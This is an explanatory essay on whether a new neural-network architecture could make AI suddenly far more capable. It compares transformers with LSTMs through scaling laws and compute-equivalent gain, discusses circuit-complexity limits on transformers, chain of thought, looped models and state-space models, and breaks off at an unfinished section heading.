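# Could a better architecture than the transformer make AI suddenly far more capable, and should architectures be limited?

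## What is an AI architecture, and what would make one better?

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The multipliers, which engineers call parameters or weights, start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs come close to the right answers. The network's architecture is the plan of which computations it performs and how they connect, and training does not change it.

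Nearly all leading AI systems share one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017 as a design for machine translation. Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Some researchers think a different architecture could get far more capability from the same computing power. Others want to limit which architectures companies may use. Both positions depend on how much the architecture contributes compared with everything else that goes into a model.

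### What counts as architecture

Replacing one kind of network layer with another, as the transformer's designers did, changes the architecture. A model can also improve while its architecture stays the same, through better data or a better training method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a claim that one newer web dataset made training ten times as efficient, though most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Switching the training method from plain stochastic gradient descent to Adam changes only the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. In the paper's experiments, the choice of rule changed efficiency by less than a factor of two.

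A model's size is also separate from its architecture. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes two versions of the same design, one with 65 million parameters and one with 213 million. The larger version, which was also trained for longer, scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, and the smaller one scored 27.3. These are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine's translation matches human ones.

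A paradigm is broader than any of these, because it includes the architecture, the training signal and the way the system learns. Most current models learn from a fixed dataset, and their weights don't change after release. A system that kept learning from its own experience would belong to a new paradigm, even if all its layers were transformer layers. We can learn little about a change of that kind from evidence about swapping one layer type for another.

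### One sentence through two networks

In the sentence "After crossing the river I arrived at the bank", we can treat each word as one token. "Bank" could mean a lender or a shore, and "river" shows that it means a shore. *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design (Uszkoreit, 2017), used nearly the same sentence with "river" at the end, because the translation network it described could use words on either side of "bank". A language model can use only the words that came before, so "river" has to come first here.

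The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language modelling before the transformer, reads the sentence one word at a time and carries a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each word, three small sub-networks called gates produce values between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of each number in the memory survives, the input gate how much new information enters, and the output gate how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. On reading "river", the LSTM can write a trace of it into the memory. That trace must then survive the updates for "I", "arrived", "at" and "the" before it can affect how the LSTM treats "bank". It will probably survive four updates but may not survive four hundred. The connection is also harder to learn over longer distances. Uszkoreit points to earlier research in which recurrent networks, the family of step-by-step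 readers that includes the LSTM, had more difficulty learning a decision the more steps it required.

A transformer has no running memory of this sort. It turns every word into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps all the vectors. In each layer it computes three further vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of every word so far, which gives one score per word. It scales the scores down and passes them through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Then it averages the values of all the words under those weights and adds the result to the old vector for "bank". If "river" has a weight of 0.7, most of what the layer adds comes from "river". This operation is attention, and its formula fits on one line:

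Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. Information from "river" reaches "bank" in a single step, even if thousands of words separate them. The 2017 design ran eight attention operations in parallel in each attention layer, followed by a small network that processed each position separately.

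A transformer can also process the words of a training text in parallel, while an LSTM has to process them in order. During training the whole sentence is available, and the network learns to predict each next word in it. An LSTM cannot start on "bank" until it has finished "the", because it needs the updated memory. In a transformer, the second layer's work on "bank" needs only the output of the first layer, so all nine words can go through a layer at once. This suits the graphics processors developers train on, which carry out thousands of operations at the same time. According to Understanding AI's newsletter article *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*, the possible speed-up is proportional to the number of words in the input. Developers could instead feed an LSTM many documents at once, but training has to store the intermediate values of every step, and with a large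 model the memory for that soon runs out. The transformer's advantage applies only to text that already exists, because it also writes one token at a time.

Attention takes more computation per token as a text gets longer, because it compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. Ten tokens make 45 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. Understanding AI estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, performs 9,216 attention operations per pair, which comes to 414,720 for a ten-token prompt and 460 billion for a 10,000-token one. The total grows with the square of the length, so a text a thousand times as long needs about a million times as much computation. An LSTM does the same amount of computation for every token, so its total grows only in proportion to the length.

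The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, which was not a problem for the sentences transformers processed in 2017. For n tokens and vectors of length d, Vaswani and colleagues give the number of operations as roughly n²·d for an attention layer and n·d² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore takes less computation as long as the text has fewer tokens than the vector has numbers (512 in their smaller model). It takes more for whole books and large bodies of program code, which is the reason for much of the search for alternatives.

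### Forward passes and chains of thought

A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's layers. Given "After crossing the river I arrived at the", the pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, perhaps "bank", appends it to the text and starts the next pass. In an ordinary transformer, every pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to an equation. Some designs with recurrent depth, however, send the values through the same layers several times.

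A model can do more computation with the same layers by writing out intermediate steps. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on the design of language models, gave an example in a September 2026 article. Asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21, the model writes down 5 and 5, computes a product of 25, and discards the pair. It then writes 3 and 7 and checks both conditions. Each token it writes becomes input to every later pass, so later passes can build on earlier results. This written working is called the chain of thought, and developers strengthen it with training that rewards answers a program can check. People can also read it, although Raschka cautions that it is not guaranteed to describe faithfully what happens inside the network.

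Chain of thought brought a large improvement without a new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the computation spent on pretraining (the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text), but made each answer substantially more expensive.

### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Such comparisons need a common unit, and it starts from the loss, the measure of error in training. Suppose that a model gives "bank" a probability of 0.25 in the sentence above. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls along a regular curve as developers spend more computation. Researchers call the curve a scaling law, and in its simplest form it reads:

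L = E + A·C^(−α)

- L is the average loss per token.
- C is the computation spent on training, in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports, are 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, some ten thousand times as much.
- E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any budget because nobody can fully predict the next word of a human text.
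- A sets the size of the remaining, reducible error.
- α, the exponent, sets how fast that error shrinks as C grows.

Researchers fit E, A and α to the results of many training runs. The formula is a short form of a longer one that has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. C is roughly 6·N·D, and the short form applies when developers divide their computation well between parameters and tokens.

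Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of only 0.093 for their transformers, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. At that value, ten times the computation removes about a fifth of the reducible error, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the computation.

The same curve can be used to express any improvement as an equivalent increase in computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) compares a model trained with computation C to a second model trained with the same C plus the innovation, then estimates the larger computation C′ that the old method would need to match the second model. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to architectures. A design that reaches the same loss with half the computation has a gain of 2. With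 an exponent of 0.093, its reducible error would be only about 6% lower at equal computation, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the computation needed.

A single number can mislead, though. If two designs share the same α and differ only in A, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design also has a larger α, the gain grows with the budget:

gain(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

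Here C is the computation that the old design uses. With invented exponents of 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one, every hundred-thousandfold increase in C multiplies the gain by ten. The curves can even cross, and Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. Measurements of the transformer's gain differ widely, partly because the gain depends on scale. For the same reason, an experiment on small models can miss a design that would perform better on large ones.

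The measure also counts only operations, not the hours they take, so it doesn't reflect the transformer's ability to train in parallel, which made very large models practical. Gundlach and colleagues note that it also leaves out the gains from FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that saves time and energy but not operations.

### Three senses of "better"

A new architecture may make it cheaper to train a model of the same quality. A company could then train a model as good as last year's for a fraction of the price, and so could its smaller rivals. Compute-equivalent gain measures the saving in compute.

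A better architecture may be more capable at equal cost. Under the scaling law, this looks equivalent to achieving the same loss at a lower cost, since a developer can keep the budget and take the lower loss. In practice the two can differ, because progress may be faster in cutting the cost of existing capabilities than in extending what the best systems can do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the weaknesses of "effective compute", which treats better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. Larger training runs have produced qualitatively new skills, often in ways that surprised the developers.

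Or the new architecture may do something that the old one cannot do with any amount of compute. An LSTM's memory has a fixed length, so an LSTM of any given size cannot repeat random text word for word beyond some length, however long it is trained. A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so it does not face that particular limit. Compute-equivalent gain is undefined in this case, because no C′ exists. To support a claim of this kind, researchers need a proof or a task on which the old design keeps failing as it grows, neither of which a scaling curve can provide.

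A sudden jump means progress within a short period that would have taken several years at the earlier rate. The gain needed for a jump depends on that rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given loss about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, a design with a gain of 100 would deliver about four and a half years of algorithmic progress at once. But developers also buy more chips every year and improve models after pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the combined effect of all three is equivalent to more than a thirtyfold increase in computation per year. At thirtyfold, the same design would bring forward the best systems by only about sixteen months. A sudden jump in what AI can do therefore requires a much larger gain than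 a sudden jump in algorithms. The gain must also arrive quickly, and a hundredfold gain that engineers work out over a decade would not be sudden by either measure.

Is a better architecture likely to bring such a jump, and should companies or governments restrict architectures? One reason to restrict them is that a design can move a model's reasoning from written text, which people can check, into internal numbers, which they mostly cannot read.

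## How large a jump did the transformer itself bring?

The switch from the LSTM to the transformer is the best-documented change of architecture in language modelling, and forecasters often start from it when predicting another such change. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain vary from about 7 to about 77, mainly because researchers compare the transformer with different older systems and at different amounts of computation.

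### The steps before 2017

In 2014 three Google researchers, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, built a translation system called Seq2Seq out of two LSTMs. One read the source sentence and compressed it into a list of numbers, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. The other wrote the translation from that list. That same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the writing network draw on every position in the source sentence, with new weights for each word it wrote. This was an early form of attention, added to a recurrent network.

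By late 2016 Google's public translation service had begun to use GNMT, which combined stacks of LSTM layers with attention. Other groups had started to use self-attention, in which the words of one text draw on each other, and one group had compared pairs of sentences using attention without a recurrent network. Most of the transformer's parts therefore existed when Vaswani and colleagues removed the LSTMs in 2017. They added the parallel attention operations and the division by √d_k, and showed that a leading translation system could work without recurrence.

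The transformer's gain depends heavily on which of these systems we compare it with. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that the transformer needed 61 times less training computation to match the translation quality of Seq2Seq, which was three years older, but only 9 times less to match GNMT, which was one year older. The factor of 61 includes attention and whatever else translation researchers had learned in three years. The factor of 9 is closer to what the 2017 design contributed, although it also includes a year of other improvements.

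Both factors count only the savings in matching the quality of an older system. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this leaves out most of the progress, because the biggest savings may come when a new method first makes some level of performance possible. Nobody trained an LSTM large enough to match the best transformers, so we can estimate those savings only by extrapolating.

### An estimate from published results

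Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress appeared in the previous section, also estimated the transformer's share of it. They collected language models' published scores on three standard test sets, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third being the Penn Treebank. After cleaning, the data covered 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent ones. They fitted a scaling law in which the loss depends on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the year of publication, and added one factor that lowers the reducible loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was a reduction of 4.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

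To convert the 4.6% into a compute-equivalent gain, they compared the predicted loss of a transformer and a non-transformer with the same parameters and data, then calculated how much the transformer's parameters and data could be reduced before its loss rose to match the other model's. The median gain was a factor of 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At the pace they estimated, that equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

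The interval includes both a modest improvement and a very large one. The method also assumes the same percentage cut in loss for every transformer, so it can't detect a gain that grows much with scale. The estimate is 7.2 for training runs of 10²⁵ operations, the size of the leading runs at the time, and still 6.6 for runs a thousandth that size. If the transformer's true advantage was much larger in large models than in small ones, the fit would blend the two into one number.

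They did not control for context length either, meaning how much preceding text a model can use, and this probably matters a great deal. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. At equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, as we would expect from the LSTM's fixed-length memory. Tests on short texts will therefore tend to show a smaller advantage for the transformer than tests on long ones. The experiment doesn't yield a compute-equivalent gain, because models with equal numbers of parameters can use different amounts of computation.

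### Training both designs side by side

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the inconsistencies of published results by training LSTMs and transformers themselves. The LSTMs had about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million, tiny by current standards. All the models learned from the same web dataset, and the team tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each design. They then fitted a curve for each design to the lowest reducible loss at each level of computation. The transformer's loss fell faster as computation increased, with an exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067.

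The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. According to the fitted curve, the transformer itself needs about 27 times as much computation to reach 2.5 as to reach 3.4, so its advantage over the LSTM nearly quadrupled over that range.

The transformers in this comparison included refinements made after 2017. The team also trained an older version that reverted four of them: the activation function, normalisation, encoding of word positions and learning-rate schedule. Together the four gave only a 1.33-fold gain, and the older version's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's. The steeper curve therefore came almost entirely with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

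The gain of about 77 is an extrapolation of both curves to the amount of computation that developers used in 2017. By a rough calculation from the published fits, an LSTM at the point where the gain reaches 77 would use well over a hundred times the computation of the largest LSTM in the experiment. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gives a gain of 352 for a transformer with an early training recipe.

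Such extensions are very sensitive to the estimated exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered brought a combined 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ operations as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The 2017 figure relies on a shorter extension, so the same error would distort it less.

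The result also depends on the choice of LSTM. Theirs had a single layer and no attention, and training adjusted it over stretches of only 32 tokens, which may have held it back. They followed a strong recipe from 2017 and found that a second layer made results worse, but they concede that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, though, which should have favoured the LSTM, given what Kaplan and colleagues found. The result is also weak evidence about newer recurrent designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a transformer with the same amount of computation.

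Gundlach and colleagues describe 77 as slightly above earlier estimates, and they credit a gain of 60 to Ho and colleagues, whose headline estimate is 7.2. Gundlach and colleagues don't explain the 60. Its likely source is Hernandez and Brown's factor of 61 for translation, which Ho and colleagues cite as an example when introducing their own estimate. If so, the agreement with 77 means less than it seems to, because the factor of 61 compares the transformer with a translation system from 2014 that predates attention.

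The 29 lies within the interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but the 77 lies outside it. The direct experiments are better evidence that the gain grows with scale, because they used fixed data and a fixed tokenizer and could detect a difference in slope, but they are weaker evidence of the gain's size in large models because they included no large models. If the older design is a plain LSTM, most of these results fit a gain of between 5 and 10 in very small models, rising to several tens at 2017 budgets. The gain over the best systems of 2016, which already had attention, was probably nearer 10.

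### Why a small test can miss a large gain

An invented example shows how two slightly different exponents lead to a growing gain. Suppose that two designs have the same reducible loss, 1, at some small amount of computation C₀. From there the loss falls as (C/C₀)^(−0.05) for the old design and as (C/C₀)^(−0.06) for the new one. If the new design uses computation C, the old design needs a larger amount C′ to reach the same loss:

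(C′/C₀)^(−0.05) = (C/C₀)^(−0.06), so C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^1.2

The gain is C′/C, which comes to (C/C₀)^0.2.

| New design's computation, C/C₀ | Old design's loss at the same C | New design's loss | Computation the old design needs to match, C′/C₀ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 10⁵ | 0.56 | 0.50 | 10⁶ | 10 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.25 | 10¹² | 100 |

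Here C is the new design's computation, while in the previous section's formula it was the old design's. Using the old design's computation changes the exponent from 0.2 to 1/6 but gives the same result, since 10⁶ to the power of 1/6 is also 10.

Researchers who tested the new design at ten times C₀ would see a difference in loss of 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed altered their models' loss by roughly that much, so the researchers might reasonably conclude that the new design brought no improvement. At 10¹⁰ times C₀ the same design would save 99% of the computation, but somebody would have to pay for a large run to find out.

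In practice the new design may even do worse at first. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared transformers with LSTMs on speech at Amazon's Alexa division. The models learned to predict the next stretch of sound from the preceding sound, using up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. At small sizes the LSTMs did better, so a laboratory that tested only small models would have kept the LSTM. But the transformers' loss fell faster as computation grew, with an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167. Halving the reducible loss took 33.7 times as much computation with a transformer and 63.5 times as much with an LSTM.

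The speech result supports the finding of different slopes, because it comes from another team and another kind of data. But the slopes differ less in speech. When LSTM computation increases tenfold, the transformer's gain grows by a factor of about 1.4 in the speech models and about 1.9 in the text models. Droppo and Elibol also measured only the error in predicting sound, and left open how well that translates into recognising words.

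It is less clear how common such growing gains are. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in pretraining lowered the loss by more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found only two such improvements among the innovations they examined: the switch to the transformer and a better division of computation between parameters and training data, which is a change in scaling policy, not architecture. In their tests, later refinements of the transformer gave about the same small percentage gain at every size.

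### Did users see a jump or a climb?

The transformer improved translation quality by a noticeable but ordinary amount. Vaswani and colleagues reported that their larger model beat the best earlier results on English-to-German translation by more than two BLEU points. By then, people had already been using translation software built on neural networks with attention for some months.

Language models then grew for five years on the same basic design. OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The details of the network mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues compared a transformer with 6 very wide layers to one with 48 narrower layers, and the losses differed by less than 3%. Better data also helped. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from newer datasets with those from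 newer model recipes since GPT-2, and a naive reading of its result is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

The public noticed a jump in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, more than five years after the transformer was introduced. OpenAI had taken a model from the GPT-3.5 series, trained it further on human feedback to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and put it on a free website. The underlying abilities had built up over several generations of models, used mostly by developers and researchers.

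The measurements also look more like gradual progress than a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues tested whether algorithmic progress sped up at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was small for every other year they tested. They did not count this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they had little data from before 2017, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

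They also divided the improvement between pairs of models among its causes, averaging each cause's contribution over all possible orders of adding them. Between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer, they attributed 79% of the improvement to more parameters and about 21% to better algorithms. Between the same LSTM and GPT-3, larger models and more data accounted for 89% of the improvement.

This accounting probably gives the transformer too little credit. It attributes the gains from larger models to scale, although the transformer's parallel training made those models practical to build. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may leave this out. They also cite an estimate that developers' computation doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, if the extrapolated gain of 352 at 2023 budgets is about right, developers who had stayed with plain LSTMs would have been about four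 years behind by 2023. This lag doesn't include the extra training time LSTMs need because they read text in order.

A four-year lead is large enough to meet the definition of a sudden jump, but it built up over six years, as budgets grew. In 2017, the transformer's gain over the best existing translation systems was worth about two years of algorithmic progress. The biggest change was that added computation improved performance more with the transformer than it had with the LSTM. The difference became large only after companies had spent far more on training than anyone was spending in 2017.

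## What can a transformer not compute, and does it matter?

A transformer processes the words of a training text in parallel, and each forward pass has a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps it can carry out in one pass when each step depends on earlier ones. Computer scientists have proved theorems about what a transformer cannot compute in a single pass, whatever its weights. An architecture without this limit might be able to do something that no amount of training would enable a transformer to do.

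### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 4 and 2. The ball moves to position 3 and then to position 5. If the same swaps happen in reverse order, the ball ends up in position 3, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find it. In problems like this, which researchers call state tracking, the text describes a series of changes and the model has to work out the final state.

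A recurrent network such as the LSTM can keep the current arrangement in memory and update it at every swap, so one layer is enough for any number of swaps. A transformer, which has no such memory, could use one layer for each swap, but then a model with 32 layers would be limited to 32 swaps.

A faster method combines the swaps in pairs. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and so do two rearrangements in a row. A network can combine all neighbouring pairs at the same time, so each round halves the length of the series. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty, or about log₂ n rounds for n swaps. The number of rounds grows very slowly, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so this method no longer fits once the series is long enough. The theorems concern whether some cleverer method would fit at every length.

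### The class TC⁰

The proofs compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each computing one bit from other bits. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps the circuit takes if gates work in parallel. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some chosen k.

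TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth can solve. As the input gets longer, the circuit can get larger, up to a fixed power of the input's length, but not deeper. In plain words, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of steps. Adding up a long list of numbers is one of them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual argument. A threshold circuit of constant depth can compute everything a layer does, including the averaging in attention. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so joining their circuits end to end gives a circuit that still has constant depth.

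The proof assumes that, for an input of n tokens, each number in the network has at most some multiple of log n bits of precision, which is enough to store the position of any token. Earlier researchers had shown that transformers with unlimited precision could simulate any computer program. Transformers with a fixed number of bits per number fall into a smaller class called AC⁰, whose circuits have no threshold gates and provably cannot determine whether most of their input bits are 1. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so on very long inputs the proof allows them more precision than they have. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

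Tracking the five cups is probably outside TC⁰. The problem belongs to NC¹, a class of circuits where each gate has at most two inputs but the depth may grow in proportion to log n, as it does when we combine swaps in pairs. NC¹ includes all of TC⁰. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) builds on a theorem by David Barrington from the 1980s. The theorem makes rearranging five objects one of the hardest problems in NC¹, because we can translate every other problem in the class into it. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track five cups through any number of swaps, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

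Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that at least one problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) lies outside TC⁰. The limit on transformers is therefore conditional. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, every fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass will get some series of swaps wrong once the series is long enough.

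Small changes to a problem can remove the difficulty. Constant-depth circuits can track four cups. They can also track a light switch that someone flips many times, because all that matters is whether the number of flips is odd or even. Chess moves can encode the five-cup problem if the notation gives only the starting and target squares. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found a sequence of twelve moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the others in place. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the position easier to follow.

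### Writing out the steps

The 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads back its own output. Such a model can write down the arrangement after each swap, so each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the last arrangement. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested small transformers on composing rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

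How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Most of the results in this table come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and later work tightened the result for log n steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Five cups at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
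| About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About n | All regular languages, and at most what a computer can solve in roughly n² time with memory proportional to n | Yes |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Yes |

A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking the five cups is one example, because they have only 120 possible arrangements. P is a far larger class and contains most of the problems we would ordinarily call efficiently solvable. If a problem lies outside P, no architecture can solve it efficiently on an ordinary computer. In this idealised setting, a new architecture could therefore use less time or computation than a transformer with a long chain of thought, but it could not make a new class of problems tractable.

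That saving could still be large, because Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical. Their positive results also assume a slightly modified normalisation step and idealised attention, which is divided evenly among the best-matching words. They prove that suitable model weights exist but don't show that training would find them.

There is some evidence that training can find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track states by writing them out, including states as hard to track as the five cups. How well the model handles problems longer than those in its training depends on the algebra of the task. The format of the written steps also matters. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And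 How to Overcome Them)* (2026), models that tracked just two objects generalised best when they wrote marker tokens and recorded the changes in value. The paper's models for five objects did not generalise in this way, and the researchers suspect they were trained too little.

### Running the layers more than once

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth design, gets its extra steps by sending the internal values through the same layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that about log n loops are enough to recognize any regular language. Their construction repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then runs nine final layers. For a thousand swaps, this comes to 10 × 8 + 9 = 89 layers. About log n loops of a different block can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network. Each loop joins pairs of shorter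 routes, doubling the length of the routes the model has checked.

Loops can therefore achieve more than the same number of written steps, since log n written steps leave a transformer within TC⁰. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) shows more generally that the number of loops corresponds to the depth of a circuit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that r loops of a constant-depth block can do no more than a circuit whose depth is proportional to r. A model with about log n loops still can't solve the most sequential problems in P, such as working out the output of any given circuit, unless every problem in P can be solved quickly in parallel (NC = P), which most theorists doubt.

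Suppose that, in the cup example, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers follows a thousand swaps by writing one token per swap. Its final answer depends on a chain of about 32,000 layers, while the looped model's answer depends on a chain of 89. In total, the looped model applies 89 layers to a thousand positions, or 89,000 layer applications, and the ordinary model applies 32 layers to two thousand positions, half of them read and half written, or 64,000. If the layers are equally large, looping saves a lot of time but no computation, so it would have no compute-equivalent gain on this task. It also replaces the written steps with steps that people cannot read, which matters for oversight.

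### Recurrent designs with the same limit

If the transformer's weakness is its lack of a running memory, an obvious remedy is to add one. State-space models, a family of designs that includes S4 and Mamba, have a memory h that they update at each word x:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

The matrix A determines how the old memory carries over, and B determines what the new word adds. This resembles the LSTM's procedure, but the update is linear, meaning it only multiplies the old memory and adds to it. A computer can therefore expand the formula into a sum of products and calculate the memories for all the words in parallel, which makes these models practical to train.

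This convenience limits what S4 and Mamba can compute. In S4, A is the same for every word. In Mamba, it can change from word to word, but it is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the memory separately. Diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, but the result of a series of swaps depends on the order. Merrill and colleagues proved that both designs are limited to TC⁰, like the transformer, so neither can track five cups through arbitrarily long series of swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion under stricter conditions on the circuits.

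They also trained the models on series of rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and recorded how many layers each design needed for more than 90% accuracy. A simple recurrent network needed one layer at every length they tried, while the transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the series got longer.

This matches the theorem, but the same three designs also needed more layers on another 60-element problem, which constant-depth circuits can solve. Either these models can't represent everything in TC⁰, or training fails to find solutions that exist. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it only weakly supports the view that the circuit limit caused the failures on five objects.

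A less restricted matrix removes the limit. In *The Illusion of State*, a one-layer variant of S4 learned the five-object task when A was a full matrix that depended on the current word. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation. It uses matrices of the form I − 2kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a vector of length 1. If k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it exchanges two numbers. Without the factor of 2, both rows would be (½, ½), and the matrix would replace both numbers with their average, losing the information about which was which.

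Such a network can follow the cups, but its memory, like the LSTM's, cannot hold every detail of a long text. A hybrid that combines recurrent layers with attention can do both. In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues show this with a task that resembles running a short program. The input is a long list of bits, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and a series of swaps among the variables. The model must give the bit that the first variable points to after all the swaps. They prove that a hybrid can solve this task at any length, that a purely recurrent model cannot, and that a transformer cannot if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In their experiments with small models, the hybrid stayed accurate on longer inputs, while the other two became less accurate.

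Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. Newer recurrent designs show some room for improvement, because a computer can combine their matrices in pairs and finish in about log n rounds. But *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that a fully nonlinear recurrent network can, given enough precision, solve the most sequential problems in P. Unless NC = P, no method can run all such networks efficiently in parallel. A design that could perform arbitrarily long chains of dependent steps in a single pass would therefore probably lose the fast training that made very large transformers practical.

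### How long is long enough?

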